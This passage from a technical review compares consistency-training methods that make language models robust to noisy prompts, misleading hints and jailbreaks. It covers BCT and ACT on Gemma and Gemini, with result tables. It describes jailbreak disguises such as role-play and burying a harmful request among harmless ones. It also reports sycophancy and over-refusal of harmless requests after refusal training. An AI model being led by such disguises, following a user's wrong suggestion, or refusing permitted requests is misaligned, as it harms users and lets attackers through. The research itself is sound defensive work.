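Minimising the loss moves the noisy predictions toward the clean ones and away from those for the unrelated task. This discourages collapse, because a model that made the same prediction for every prompt would have a loss of zero, and the loss can go well below zero.

Unlike BCT and ACT, CoIPO has no frozen reference model, so training can also change the model's predictions on clean prompts. The formula also doesn't reward correct answers. But the published settings include a "contrastive loss ratio" of 1,000, which suggests that Yang and colleagues added this loss to ordinary supervised training.

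The hidden-state loss, CoIN, is an older method that compares final hidden states. It raises the cosine similarity between the states of prompts with the same meaning and lowers it for prompts with different meanings. The paper's appendix reverses these directions, presumably by mistake, since a loss that separated matching prompts would be unlikely to have beaten supervised training on both 7B models.

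The tests covered five classification tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The last column of the table below shows accuracy averaged over the four kinds of noise.

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | None | 55.1% | 44.5% |
| | Labelled noisy examples | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| | CoIN (hidden states) | 61.9% | 57.8% |
| | CoIPO (outputs) | 67.0% | 63.1% |
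| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| | Labelled noisy examples | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| | CoIN (hidden states) | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| | CoIPO (outputs) | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| | Labelled noisy examples | 80.2% | 79.7% |
| | CoIN (hidden states) | 74.9% | 71.1% |
| | CoIPO (outputs) | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| | Labelled noisy examples | 84.2% | 84.0% |
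| | CoIN (hidden states) | 82.8% | 81.5% |
| | CoIPO (outputs) | 85.4% | 84.9% |

CoIPO beat CoIN on every model, on both clean and noisy prompts. On Alpaca, its lead was 5.1 points on clean prompts and 5.3 on noisy ones, so almost none of the advantage came from better resistance to noise. On Qwen2.5-7B, the lead grew from 1.0 point on clean prompts to 2.2 on noisy ones. Both methods took about 62 seconds per training iteration, the same as supervised training.

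Training on labelled noisy examples gave the smallest gap between clean and noisy accuracy on three of the four models. After this training, noise lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on Alpaca, 0.5 on the 14B model and 0.2 on the 72B model, compared with 3.9, 1.3 and 0.6 after CoIPO. CoIPO's higher scores on noisy prompts therefore come mostly from higher accuracy overall. Its lead over training on labelled examples on these prompts shrank as the Qwen models grew, from 6.8 points to 3.9 and then 0.9.

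The supervised baseline may have been weak. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, Alpaca scored 46.5% on clean prompts after supervised training, which is worse than both guessing and the untrained model's 52.5%. A better-tuned baseline might have closed more of the gap.

CoIN lowered the 14B model's clean accuracy by five points, but Yang and colleagues used the same training procedure at every size, so the settings may have suited the 7B models better. CoIN also matches representations only at the last layer, while ACT matches them at every layer. The experiment is therefore good evidence for CoIPO over CoIN on short classification answers, but much weaker evidence about matching logits versus matching representations in general. The published settings list one random seed and 300 evaluation samples, so the lead of one or two points on Qwen2.5-7B could be noise.

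The averages hide some failures, such as in spotting duplicate questions, where typos lowered the accuracy of the CoIPO-trained Alpaca from 66.0% to 48.5%. Outside the training tasks, CoIPO raised the Qwen models' scores on school arithmetic by 4 to 9 points and lowered Alpaca's by about one. On a test of short Python programs, the 7B Qwen model lost 2.8 points, while the 14B and 72B models gained 6.8 and 2.8. These results show no sign of a general loss of ability, but the tests used clean prompts and did not measure the effect of noise on arithmetic or code.

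### What a consistency term adds to labels

CoIPO's comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the correct answers and how much from the consistency term. Qiang and colleagues separated the two in their work on voice assistants. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7b on commands and tested it with synonyms, paraphrases and oronyms, which are phrases that sound alike but differ in meaning. One oronym changed "give me more lite" to "give mi moore lite". The model treated "mi moore" as a person's name and tried to look up an email contact instead of turning up the lights.

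Noise reduced accuracy at identifying the intent by 9% to 17% in relative terms. The score for details such as times and names fell by 10% to 41%, and oronyms lowered it the most. The table shows how much of these losses each kind of training recovered, averaged over the three kinds of noise. All versions also trained on the clean commands with correct labels.

| Added training | Extra examples | Intent loss recovered | Detail loss recovered |
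|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon term only | 3,000–6,000 | 9% | 15% |
| Labelled noisy commands | 3,000–6,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Labelled noisy commands | About 50,000 | 58% | 59% |
| Labelled noisy commands and Jensen-Shannon term | 3,000–6,000 | 59% | 69% |

The Jensen-Shannon term did little alone, but added 13 and 20 points when the noisy commands also had labels. This may be because a model can lower the divergence by making both predictions less confident, whereas training on labels also pushes it toward a particular prediction. The term's weight may matter too, since Qiang and colleagues had to tune the weights separately for each dataset.

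Training on about ten times as many labelled examples almost matched the combined method on intents and beat it on the details of paraphrased commands, recovering 74% of the loss compared with 60%. The consistency term therefore mainly reduced the amount of labelled data needed. That is useful when noisy examples are expensive, but a program can generate typos and synonyms at almost no cost.

These recovery figures compare each model's noisy score with its own clean score, so they don't measure whether training changed clean accuracy. A model that got worse on clean commands could appear more robust.

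Some of the noise may also have changed the right answer. One paraphrase turned "create an alarm for today at ten am" into "set a reminder for today at ten am". Before consistency training, the model classified the new command as a calendar event. Qiang and colleagues counted this as an error, though many users would want a reminder to go in their calendar. After training, the model set an alarm, which they counted as a success.

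### Voting across prompt formats

For many tasks, no single wording deserves to be the clean prompt. A question about whether one sentence follows from another can end with "True or false?" or "Does this imply that...?", and neither is the original. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, let the model vote instead. Their method, F2C, uses no correct labels and works on one question at a time:

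1. The model answers the question in every available format, of which there are 4 to 15 depending on the dataset.
2. If more than half of the formats give the same answer, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise the method skips the question.
3. Cross-entropy trains the model to give the target answer in every format.
4. A divergence term takes the formats that chose the target most confidently and draws the others toward their average distribution. A Jensen-Shannon term also keeps the confident formats close to one another.

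Step 4 compares probabilities over the vocabulary at the answer tokens, not hidden states, although Hejabi and colleagues call it "representation alignment". This report therefore classifies all of F2C as output matching. Step 3 resembles BCT but uses the majority answer as the target instead of a clean one, and step 4 is distribution matching, mostly with reverse KL.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets and measured F1 and agreement. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen formats give the same answer. F2C raised average F1 from 47.5 to 56.5 and agreement from 66.9% to 78.5%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, F1 rose by 8.0 points and agreement by 14.2.

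Nearly all of this improvement came from the vote. Steps 1 to 3 alone raised Qwen's F1 by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7, compared with 8.9 and 11.6 for the full method. Qiang's divergence term added more than F2C's remaining steps did, but it supplemented a few thousand noisy examples, while F2C already trains on every format of each question. In both studies, though, most of the improvement came from training toward a definite answer.

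An older method, swarm distillation, trains without a definite answer as the target. It picks pairs of formats and trains each one's distribution toward the other's, so all of them drift toward their average, including the ones that were wrong. It raised F1 by only 1.4 points and slightly reduced agreement, but it had the best F1 on three datasets, the ones where Hejabi and colleagues found the majority answer least reliable. On one of these, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, F2C raised agreement from 85% to 87% but lowered F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

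On five formats not used in training, F1 and agreement rose on four datasets, and generally rose further with more training formats. Training on one dataset and testing on another improved F1 in 74 of 80 pairs, by 7.6 points on average, so part of the improvement probably reflects a general skill such as following the answer format. F2C also made the final hidden states for different formats more alike on 10 of the 11 datasets, although its loss has no term for hidden-state similarity.

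Changing the format is a mild perturbation, and Hejabi and colleagues did not test typos or other edits to the words. Voting also requires several versions of each question during training, which are easy to produce with templates but harder with real user messages.

### Paraphrases of open-ended requests

In classification tasks, a model can be consistent by choosing the same label each time. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) studied ordinary chatbot requests, which have free-text answers. Its test contains 100 requests with 10 paraphrases each. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against GPT-4's answer to the original request, and the win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

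Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), does not need written paraphrases. It adds a vector $\delta$ to the hidden states at one layer, as a stand-in for the effect of rewording. Let $J_0$ be the ordinary loss on a reference answer and $J_\delta$ the loss with the vector added. LAP alternates between two problems:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; |J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon, \qquad\qquad \min_{\theta}\; J_\delta$$

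Fu and Barez search for the largest shift $\delta$ that barely changes how well the model predicts the answer. They reason that a faithful paraphrase should not make the right answer much less likely. They look for large shifts because, in an earlier test on Llama-2-13b-chat, the paraphrases with the worst answers tended to lie further from the original request in the model's hidden states. They then train the model to give the reference answer despite the shift.

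LAP changes hidden states but trains the model towards a written answer. It isn't representation matching, because no loss term brings two internal states together. It is closer to SMART, but it searches at a hidden layer and uses a supervised loss. The limit $\epsilon$ may also reduce LAP's effect, because a shift that barely raises the loss leaves the training step little to correct.

Fu and Barez compared LAP with two methods that used the same 10,000 written paraphrases. Data augmentation adds these paraphrases to the training set, while the output-matching baseline trains the model to give the same response to a paraphrase as to the original request. The worst-case column uses the paraphrase with the lowest win rate for each request.

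| Model | Training | Original request | Average paraphrase | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.1% | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| | Data augmentation | 11.5% | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| | Output matching | 10.8% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| | LAP | 12.6% | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.9% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| | Data augmentation | 9.7% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| | Output matching | 8.7% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
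| | LAP | 11.1% | 14.1% | 1.6% |

Output matching raised the worst-case win rate on both models but lowered the average. On Llama 3 8B, the win rate for the best paraphrase of each request also fell, from 47.2% to 37.8%, so answer quality varied less across paraphrases partly because the best answers got worse.

The worst-case differences are too small to rank the methods. In a separate ablation on the same model and test, LAP scored 5.0% on the worst paraphrase and 17.9% on average, compared with 2.0% and 15.5% in the main results. The 3.0-point worst-case gap between these LAP runs is larger than any worst-case gap between methods in the table. Output matching's loss of 3.8 points on the average paraphrase deserves more weight because it is somewhat larger than the variation between the LAP runs and output matching also has a loss on Mistral.

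None of these methods had much effect on general ability. Over six standard tests of knowledge and common sense, Llama 3 8B averaged 59.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, 60.2% with output matching and 60.4% with LAP. Mistral averaged 58.7%, 58.3% and 58.4%, respectively. These tests use clean questions with fixed options, so they would not detect the decline in open-ended answers described above.

### Matching hidden states in summaries and sentence vectors

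Longer outputs raise another problem, because a summary can stay nearly the same overall and still get one name or conclusion wrong. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* therefore applies its segment-by-segment matching of hidden states to summaries. If $d_u$ is the cosine distance for segment $u$ after the segments have been lined up, and there are $U$ segments, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sem}} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u} d_u + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{u} e^{\beta d_u}$$

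The average covers the whole summary. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so it gives extra weight to the segment that moved most. The full method, S2R2, adds the usual loss on the reference summary and a penalty on the size of the LoRA correction.

The experiments compared S2R2 with SMART and R3F, the two output-smoothing methods from the early classifier work. The test articles contained typos with deleted words, synonyms, or full paraphrases. The experiments measured the relative change in ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with the reference summary, and the semantic distance between the model's summaries of the clean and noisy articles. Lower is better for both.

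The results are mixed. With the small model BART on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the ROUGE-L change averaged about 0.3% for S2R2, 0.6% for SMART and 8.1% for R3F, but SMART had a slightly lower semantic distance than S2R2 (0.18 against 0.20). On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, SMART had a smaller ROUGE-L change than S2R2 but a higher semantic distance. With Mistral 7B on medical papers, the ROUGE-L change was 7.5% for S2R2 and 12.4% for SMART, but S2R2 had the highest semantic distance of the three methods.

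With a T5 model on the same medical papers, typos changed ROUGE-L by 32% after training with S2R2 and by 5% after training with SMART. The paper suggests that legitimate rewording may explain part of such changes. But typos changed only about 8% of the words in the S2R2 summaries, so rewording probably explains little of the 32% change. Another possible explanation is a very low score on inputs without typos, which would make a small absolute change large in relative terms.

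This comparison can't show whether matching logits or matching hidden states works better, because S2R2 differs in too many other ways from the methods it was compared with. It trains on real text edits of the kind used in the tests, while SMART and R3F perturb only the word vectors. S2R2 also constrains the LoRA weights, which could make a model more stable even without matching hidden states.

*CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) freezes BERT, averages its final hidden states into one vector per sentence, and trains a small network to compress that vector from 768 numbers to 128. A contrastive loss pulls the compressed vectors of a sentence and its noisy version together and pushes the vectors of other sentences away. A second network is trained to rebuild the clean sentence's BERT vector from the noisy sentence's compressed vector, so that the compression cannot discard everything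 that distinguishes sentences.

When synonyms replaced 10% of the content words, CDAE's vectors for the clean and noisy text had a cosine similarity of 0.97, and a search with one vector found the other 99.8% of the time. With 90% replaced, the similarity was 0.85 and the search succeeded 91% of the time. Deleting 90% of the content words instead reduced the success rate to 47%. CDAE's vectors were more stable than those of plain BERT and of SimCSE, a method for training sentence vectors.

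Stability at the extreme settings isn't clearly desirable, because a sentence that has lost nine out of ten content words no longer means what it did. The results also cover only the vectors, not any answers computed from them. CDAE may be useful for search engines that compare sentence vectors, but the results give no direct evidence that a chatbot would answer misspelled questions better.

### Cleaning the prompt first

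All of these methods change the model so that it can cope with noise. An alternative is to remove the noise before the model sees the prompt. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared this with representation matching on Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large. They edited only the task instruction, such as "Analyze the tone of this statement", and left the text to be classified unchanged. They searched for the typos or word replacements that reduced accuracy most, so the noise was harsher than accidental errors.

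For representation matching, they averaged the hidden states over all the instruction's tokens at one layer (the middle layer in Llama 3) and minimised the cosine distance between the clean and noisy averages. For cleaning, they asked the model to restore the original instruction, with three worked examples in the prompt. In the repeated version, the model edited its own output until nothing changed, up to five times. They also fine-tuned a cleaning model on the 2,882 pairs of clean and noisy text used for representation matching.

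| Method | Relative loss, typos | Relative loss, word replacements | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | 80.1% |
| Matching hidden states | 5.3% | 11.3% | 79.8% |
| Cleaning | 1.6% | 13.0% | 80.0% |
| Repeated cleaning | 1.5% | 12.5% | 80.0% |
| Repeated cleaning, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 7.2% | 79.1% |
| Majority vote over five rewrites | 3.7% | 13.0% | 80.0% |

Cleaning removed most of the damage from typos without any training. On word replacements, matching hidden states did better than untrained cleaning. The original word is usually recognizable from a misspelling but may not be from a replacement. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the same kind of attack changed "its grammar" to "ses typist", which leaves little to restore. Fine-tuning helped the cleaning model most with word replacements, perhaps because the model learned the attack's patterns. Overall, the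 fine-tuned model removed 59% of the average loss, compared with 34% for matching hidden states on the same data, but lowered clean accuracy by one point.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried cleaning the instruction by replacing important words to maximize its probability under a small language model, but this made the losses 16% larger.

The experiment favoured cleaning because the worked examples closely resembled the test instructions and the prompt listed the class labels that the model must not alter. It also tested a weak form of representation matching, which constrained only a single averaged layer. When Irpan and colleagues directly overwrote a model's internal states, changing one middle layer had far less effect than changing all the layers.

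Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5-7B. BATPrompt, which repairs noisy prompts using worked examples, scored 73.4% under noise, ten points below CoIPO. But the untrained model scored 75.3% on clean prompts, so even perfect cleaning would have left it far behind a model trained on this type of task. BATPrompt recovered about half of the points that the untrained model had lost to noise. It took an extra 16 seconds per prompt, whereas CoIPO adds no time after training.

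The value of cleaning also depends on whether the prompt contains errors. Fu and Barez tested a method in which the model rewrites each request to its own liking before answering. The average win rate on paraphrases fell from 15.4% to 6.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 12.6% to 7.4% for Mistral 7B. A paraphrase has no errors to correct, so rewriting it has little benefit and may change what the user asked for.

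## Experiments on misleading cues and jailbreaks in Gemma and Gemini

A misleading hint contains no typo for a cleaning step to fix, so the model has to learn to ignore it. Chua and colleagues tested whether BCT could teach this to GPT-3.5. They trained the model on one kind of hint, a user suggesting an answer, and tested it on new sets of questions. The biased reasoning rate for that hint fell from 23% to 3%. The control model, which trained on its own answers to clean prompts, still had a 16% rate, so most of the gain came from the consistency objective. Across eight other kinds of cue, the average rate fell from 43% to 27% with BCT and to 38% with the control. Clean accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5% with BCT and to 61.1% with the control.

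Training a model to ignore hints evidently doesn't make it less sensitive to ordinary rewording. When Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten paraphrases, the model's answers varied slightly more after BCT than before, and just as much as the control model's.

Chua and colleagues tested only one model and one loss. Irpan, Turner and colleagues were the first to directly compare BCT and ACT, on both hints and jailbreaks.

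### Models, training data and baselines

The comparison covers five Google models: Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion), and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model. Gemini can reason at length before answering, but the researchers turned this off.

The sycophancy experiments used questions from three existing test sets and added a statement that the user preferred an incorrect answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with and without such hints.

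The jailbreak training pairs were built from harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection. The researchers disguised each request, for example with a role-play or by hiding it in a long list of harmless requests, and kept only the pairs in which the disguise turned a refusal into an answer. The jailbreak test used two other collections, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, with a mix of familiar and new attack types. The list of test prompts was fixed, so no attacker adapted to the trained models.

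Irpan and colleagues used two baselines, DPO and stale fine-tuning. Stale fine-tuning works like BCT but takes the target answers from an older model. They also tried a method that only penalises harmful answers, but they could not get it to work well and left it out.

They trained each method with several learning rates and reported the run with the best harmonic mean of two scores:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

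For sycophancy, $a$ is the share of hinted questions on which the model avoids the suggested answer, and $b$ is its accuracy on MMLU without hints. For jailbreaks, $a$ is the share of attacks that fail, and $b$ is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. The researchers chose the jailbreak runs using validation sets separate from the test data.

### Sycophancy

Each cell below gives the share of suggested answers avoided, followed by clean MMLU accuracy, both in percent.

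| Model | Original | ACT | BCT | DPO | Stale fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
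| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

ACT and BCT performed about equally well on average across the five models, with ACT raising the avoidance rate from 67.0% to 77.3% and BCT raising it to 76.9%. ACT led by more than two points on both Gemma 2 models, and BCT led by 2.5 points on Gemini. The confidence intervals, about one point either way, reflect only the choice of test questions and not variation between training runs, which Chua and colleagues reduced by averaging eight runs. Repeating the training could therefore erase or reverse gaps of two points.

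ACT lowered clean accuracy from 61.0% to 58.6% on Gemma 2 2B and from 90.3% to 87.8% on Gemini, while BCT raised it slightly on Gemma 2 2B and lowered it by 1.2 points on Gemini. ACT made Gemini slightly more resistant to hints, but not enough to offset the lost accuracy, so its combined score fell from 0.881 to 0.872. Both methods raised clean accuracy a little on the other three models. ACT's largest gain was 1.9 points, on Gemma 3 27B. Irpan and colleagues suggest that ACT may help a model focus on relevant facts, or may simply prepare it for multiple-choice questions. The second explanation does not depend on anything specific to ACT, because the training questions had the same format as the test.

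None of the models became immune to hints. Even a model that ignored every hint would score below 100%, because some of its ordinary mistakes would match the suggested answer. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of clean questions wrong. If it spread these errors evenly over three wrong options, 13% of its answers would match the suggestion by chance, and its best possible score would be about 87%. By this rough estimate, ACT closed between 40% and 55% of the gap to the best possible score on the Gemma models, and BCT between 34% and 45%. On Gemini, which had the smallest gap, BCT closed about 30% and ACT about 6%.

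Part of BCT's gain may come from training the model on its own clean answers rather than from consistency. In Chua's experiment, that kind of training alone removed more than a quarter of the bias. Irpan and colleagues measured BCT's gain against the original model, not against a model trained this way. ACT doesn't train on answers, so this effect can't explain its gains.

The hints that Irpan and colleagues describe always favour a wrong answer, unlike the random hints in Chua's experiment, so a model that learned to reject every suggestion would get a perfect score. The trained models probably did not learn to do this, since none came close to the score expected from merely ignoring hints. Testing them with correct hints would show whether they did.

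DPO had the best result on Gemma 2 2B but made Gemini more sycophantic, lowering its avoidance rate from 86% to 73%.

### Jailbreaks

BCT defended against jailbreaks better than ACT on every model. The table gives the ASR on the two sets of attacks and the share of harmless requests answered on two over-refusal tests, XSTest and WildJailbreak.

| Model | Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
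|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 54.4% | 39.2% | 69.8% | 95.2% |
| | ACT | 16.9% | 21.9% | 69.8% | 93.3% |
| | BCT | 2.1% | 16.8% | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 71.3% | 44.4% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| | ACT | 13.5% | 24.6% | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 17.4% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 88.8% | 51.4% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| | ACT | 72.4% | 43.2% | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| | BCT | 33.7% | 20.3% | 86.0% | 92.4% |
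| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

BCT's lead on ClearHarm was 10 to 15 points on the Gemma 2 models but 39 to 49 points on Gemma 3 and Gemini. ACT eliminated 69% and 81% of the successful attacks on the two Gemma 2 models but only 18% to 26% on the three newer ones. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the small and large versions of Gemma 2 behaved alike. The short shared suffix doesn't fully explain it either, because ACT worked well on Gemma 2 with the same types of attack. The learning-rate search may have suited the older models better, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

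Whether ACT or BCT works better may also depend on the test. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, ACT resists attacks better than BCT on most models when the attacker adapts to the defence.

DPO reduced successful attacks about as much as BCT on most models, and more on some. All five models answered fewer of the WildJailbreak requests after DPO than after BCT, with Gemini lowest at 63.8%.

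### The cost in refused requests

ACT rarely made models refuse harmless requests, which is its advantage over BCT. Compared with the original models, BCT lowered the share of harmless requests answered in nine of ten comparisons, and ACT lowered it in three. The largest difference was on Gemini, which originally answered 98.1% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, but answered 73.1% after BCT and 95.2% after ACT.

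Most of the other differences are too small to interpret individually. XSTest had 86 prompts in this experiment and WildJailbreak had 105, so one prompt changes the score by about one point. BCT's loss on Gemma 2 27B amounts to two or three prompts on each test. Its drop on Gemini is much larger, since the BCT-trained model refused about 28 WildJailbreak requests and the original refused two. ACT also did worse relative to the original model on Gemini than on Gemma. It answered seven fewer XSTest prompts than the original Gemini model, although the confidence intervals overlap.

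Gemini 2.5 Flash itself judged which responses were refusals. Irpan and colleagues checked its judgments by hand on difficult cases. They agreed with it about whether the answer was unsafe on 91% of 80 responses, but about whether the model had refused a harmless request on only 79% of 104 responses. Errors at a similar rate could explain a difference of two or three prompts, but not a difference of 26.

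In this experiment, Gemini sometimes refused by declining outright and sometimes by playing along with a role-play without giving any harmful information. After ACT, it played along in this way more often and explained its refusals more. Irpan and colleagues think BCT may produce more uniform replies because it trains on specific words.

They speculate that ACT teaches a model to recognise fewer unsafe prompts but raise fewer false alarms. A simpler possibility is that ACT changed the newer models less, which would leave both their weaknesses and their helpfulness intact. The best evidence against this is from Gemma 2 27B, where ACT reduced the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% and the model answered slightly more harmless requests than before.

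The selection rule also affects the comparison. On the average test results for Gemini, the harmonic mean is 58 for the original model, 73 for ACT and 84 for BCT, so the rule favours BCT despite its extra refusals because its ASR is much lower. Irpan and colleagues report that other BCT settings gave a milder defence with less over-refusal. A developer whose users seldom send harmful requests might prefer one of those settings. Comparing the two methods at the same ASR would better show whether ACT causes less over-refusal.

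Refusal training may also have reduced Gemini's general ability. After BCT on jailbreaks, it scored 85.4% on MMLU, compared with 90.3% for the original model in the sycophancy experiment. If both tests used the same set-up, that is a loss of nearly five points. The two Gemma 3 models show no loss in the corresponding BCT scores. There are no such figures for ACT.

### Would harmless examples have fixed it?

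All the jailbreak runs left out the clean anchor, so nothing in BCT's data discouraged over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues left it out deliberately to compare the methods in isolation, and expected that mixing in suitable harmless examples would fix the problem.

Other work on refusal training suggests that over-refusal is a general side effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned models on refusals written by GPT-4o. After this training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Early in training, a smaller model became more likely to refuse even a normal prompt.

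The wording of the refusals appears to matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated each refusal into a stock statement, such as an apology, and the reasons for refusing. Training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. This may help explain the difference between BCT and ACT, because BCT trains on the full text of each refusal and ACT on none of it.

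But harmless examples don't always help. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 harmless requests containing the kinds of phrases that trigger refusals. In one experiment with a Llama 3 model, training with the general instructions gave strong safety, but the model still refused 67% of the harmless requests in one test. The small matched set gave a better overall balance. None of these papers used BCT, but together they suggest that the expected fix would depend on choosing harmless examples that resemble the attacks.

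### Combining ACT and BCT

Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini on both losses at once, using the settings that had worked best for each method alone. The table averages the results over the two attack sets and the two over-refusal tests.

| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT | 6.6% | 75.7% |

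The combined model behaved like the one trained with BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues attribute this to the small weight on ACT's loss and think that a better balance might improve the result. The two losses could also conflict, since BCT moved activations further apart in a separate experiment. A single run with one pair of weights isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations or to rule out a combination that keeps BCT's defence with fewer refusals.

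### Fresh and stale answers

Irpan and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the target answers come from the current model or an older one. They did not test the effect of answers that follow outdated guidelines.

In the sycophancy experiment, the stale answers came from GPT-3.5. Training on them hurt Gemini most, lowering its clean accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and making it more sycophantic. Gemma 2 2B lost 8.2 points of clean accuracy, and the other three models lost at most 1.7. GPT-3.5 was probably no weaker than Gemma 2 2B, so a less capable teacher is unlikely to explain Gemma 2 2B's loss. GPT-3.5 also comes from another developer and writes in a different style. The experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of age, and Irpan and colleagues leave the question open.

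The jailbreak experiment used a closer match, taking the stale answers from the previous generation of the same model family.

| Model | Source of the answers | ClearHarm ASR | WildJailbreak answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2 | 3.9% | 81.9% | 64.3% |
| | Itself (BCT) | 33.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 | 6.1% | 69.9% | 81.1% |
| | Itself (BCT) | 11.0% | 89.4% | 82.7% |
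| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| | Itself (BCT) | 2.9% | 73.1% | 85.4% |

With fresh answers, all three models scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on MMLU, but they did not consistently defend better against jailbreaks. On each model, the version that blocked more ClearHarm attacks also refused more harmless requests, so the source of the answers seems to have changed how readily the model refused rather than how well it told harmful from harmless requests. The main reasons to use fresh answers are therefore the sycophancy results and convenience, since a developer who changes the model's guidelines can regenerate the targets automatically. Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it simplifies the training pipeline.

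BCT trains on answers the model generated before training, which become outdated as the model changes. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests on-policy training, in which the model keeps generating new answers and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores each token. Across three non-Google models, the share of answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion averaged 15.4% before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods cut the attack success rate from over 30% to between 0% and 4%.

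The difference in general ability was larger. After sycophancy training with BCT, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. With on-policy training, it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. BCT on jailbreaks reduced the same model's accuracy to single digits on all three tests. Training a model on its own answers can evidently still do serious damage. Han and colleagues also changed the loss from cross-entropy to reverse KL for on-policy training, so constant resampling may not explain the whole difference between the methods.

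In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) varied such choices separately in 1,200 training runs on two small models. In their set-up, one copy of the model reads a reference answer and teaches another copy that can't see it. Fine-tuning directly on the reference answers taught the new task best in most cases, but most self-taught versions kept more general ability for the same amount learned. They kept almost the same amount whether the teacher or the learner wrote the practice answers. These runs taught new tasks rather than resistance to hints or attacks, but they support using a model's own answers more than they support generating new ones at every step.

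## Experiments across six kinds of perturbation

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT on hints and jailbreaks, using only Google models. Gautam and colleagues repeated both tests on more model families and added four perturbations: biographical facts that draw a model into a persona, hostile text at the start of the answer, repeated rejection by the user, and a system prompt that triggers bad behaviour learned in earlier training. They also tested two more losses, MLPCT and AttCT, which match MLP activations and attention weights respectively. All the training used LoRA, so the losses could rank differently when every weight is trained.

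### Misleading hints

The bias measure is again the biased reasoning rate (BRR):

$$\mathrm{BRR} = P(\text{suggested wrong answer} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{no hint})$$

If a model picks a wrong option 60% of the time when the user suggests it and 10% of the time otherwise, its BRR is 0.50. The ratio of the BRR after training to the BRR before training is 1 if the BRR did not change and 0 if the hint no longer has any effect.

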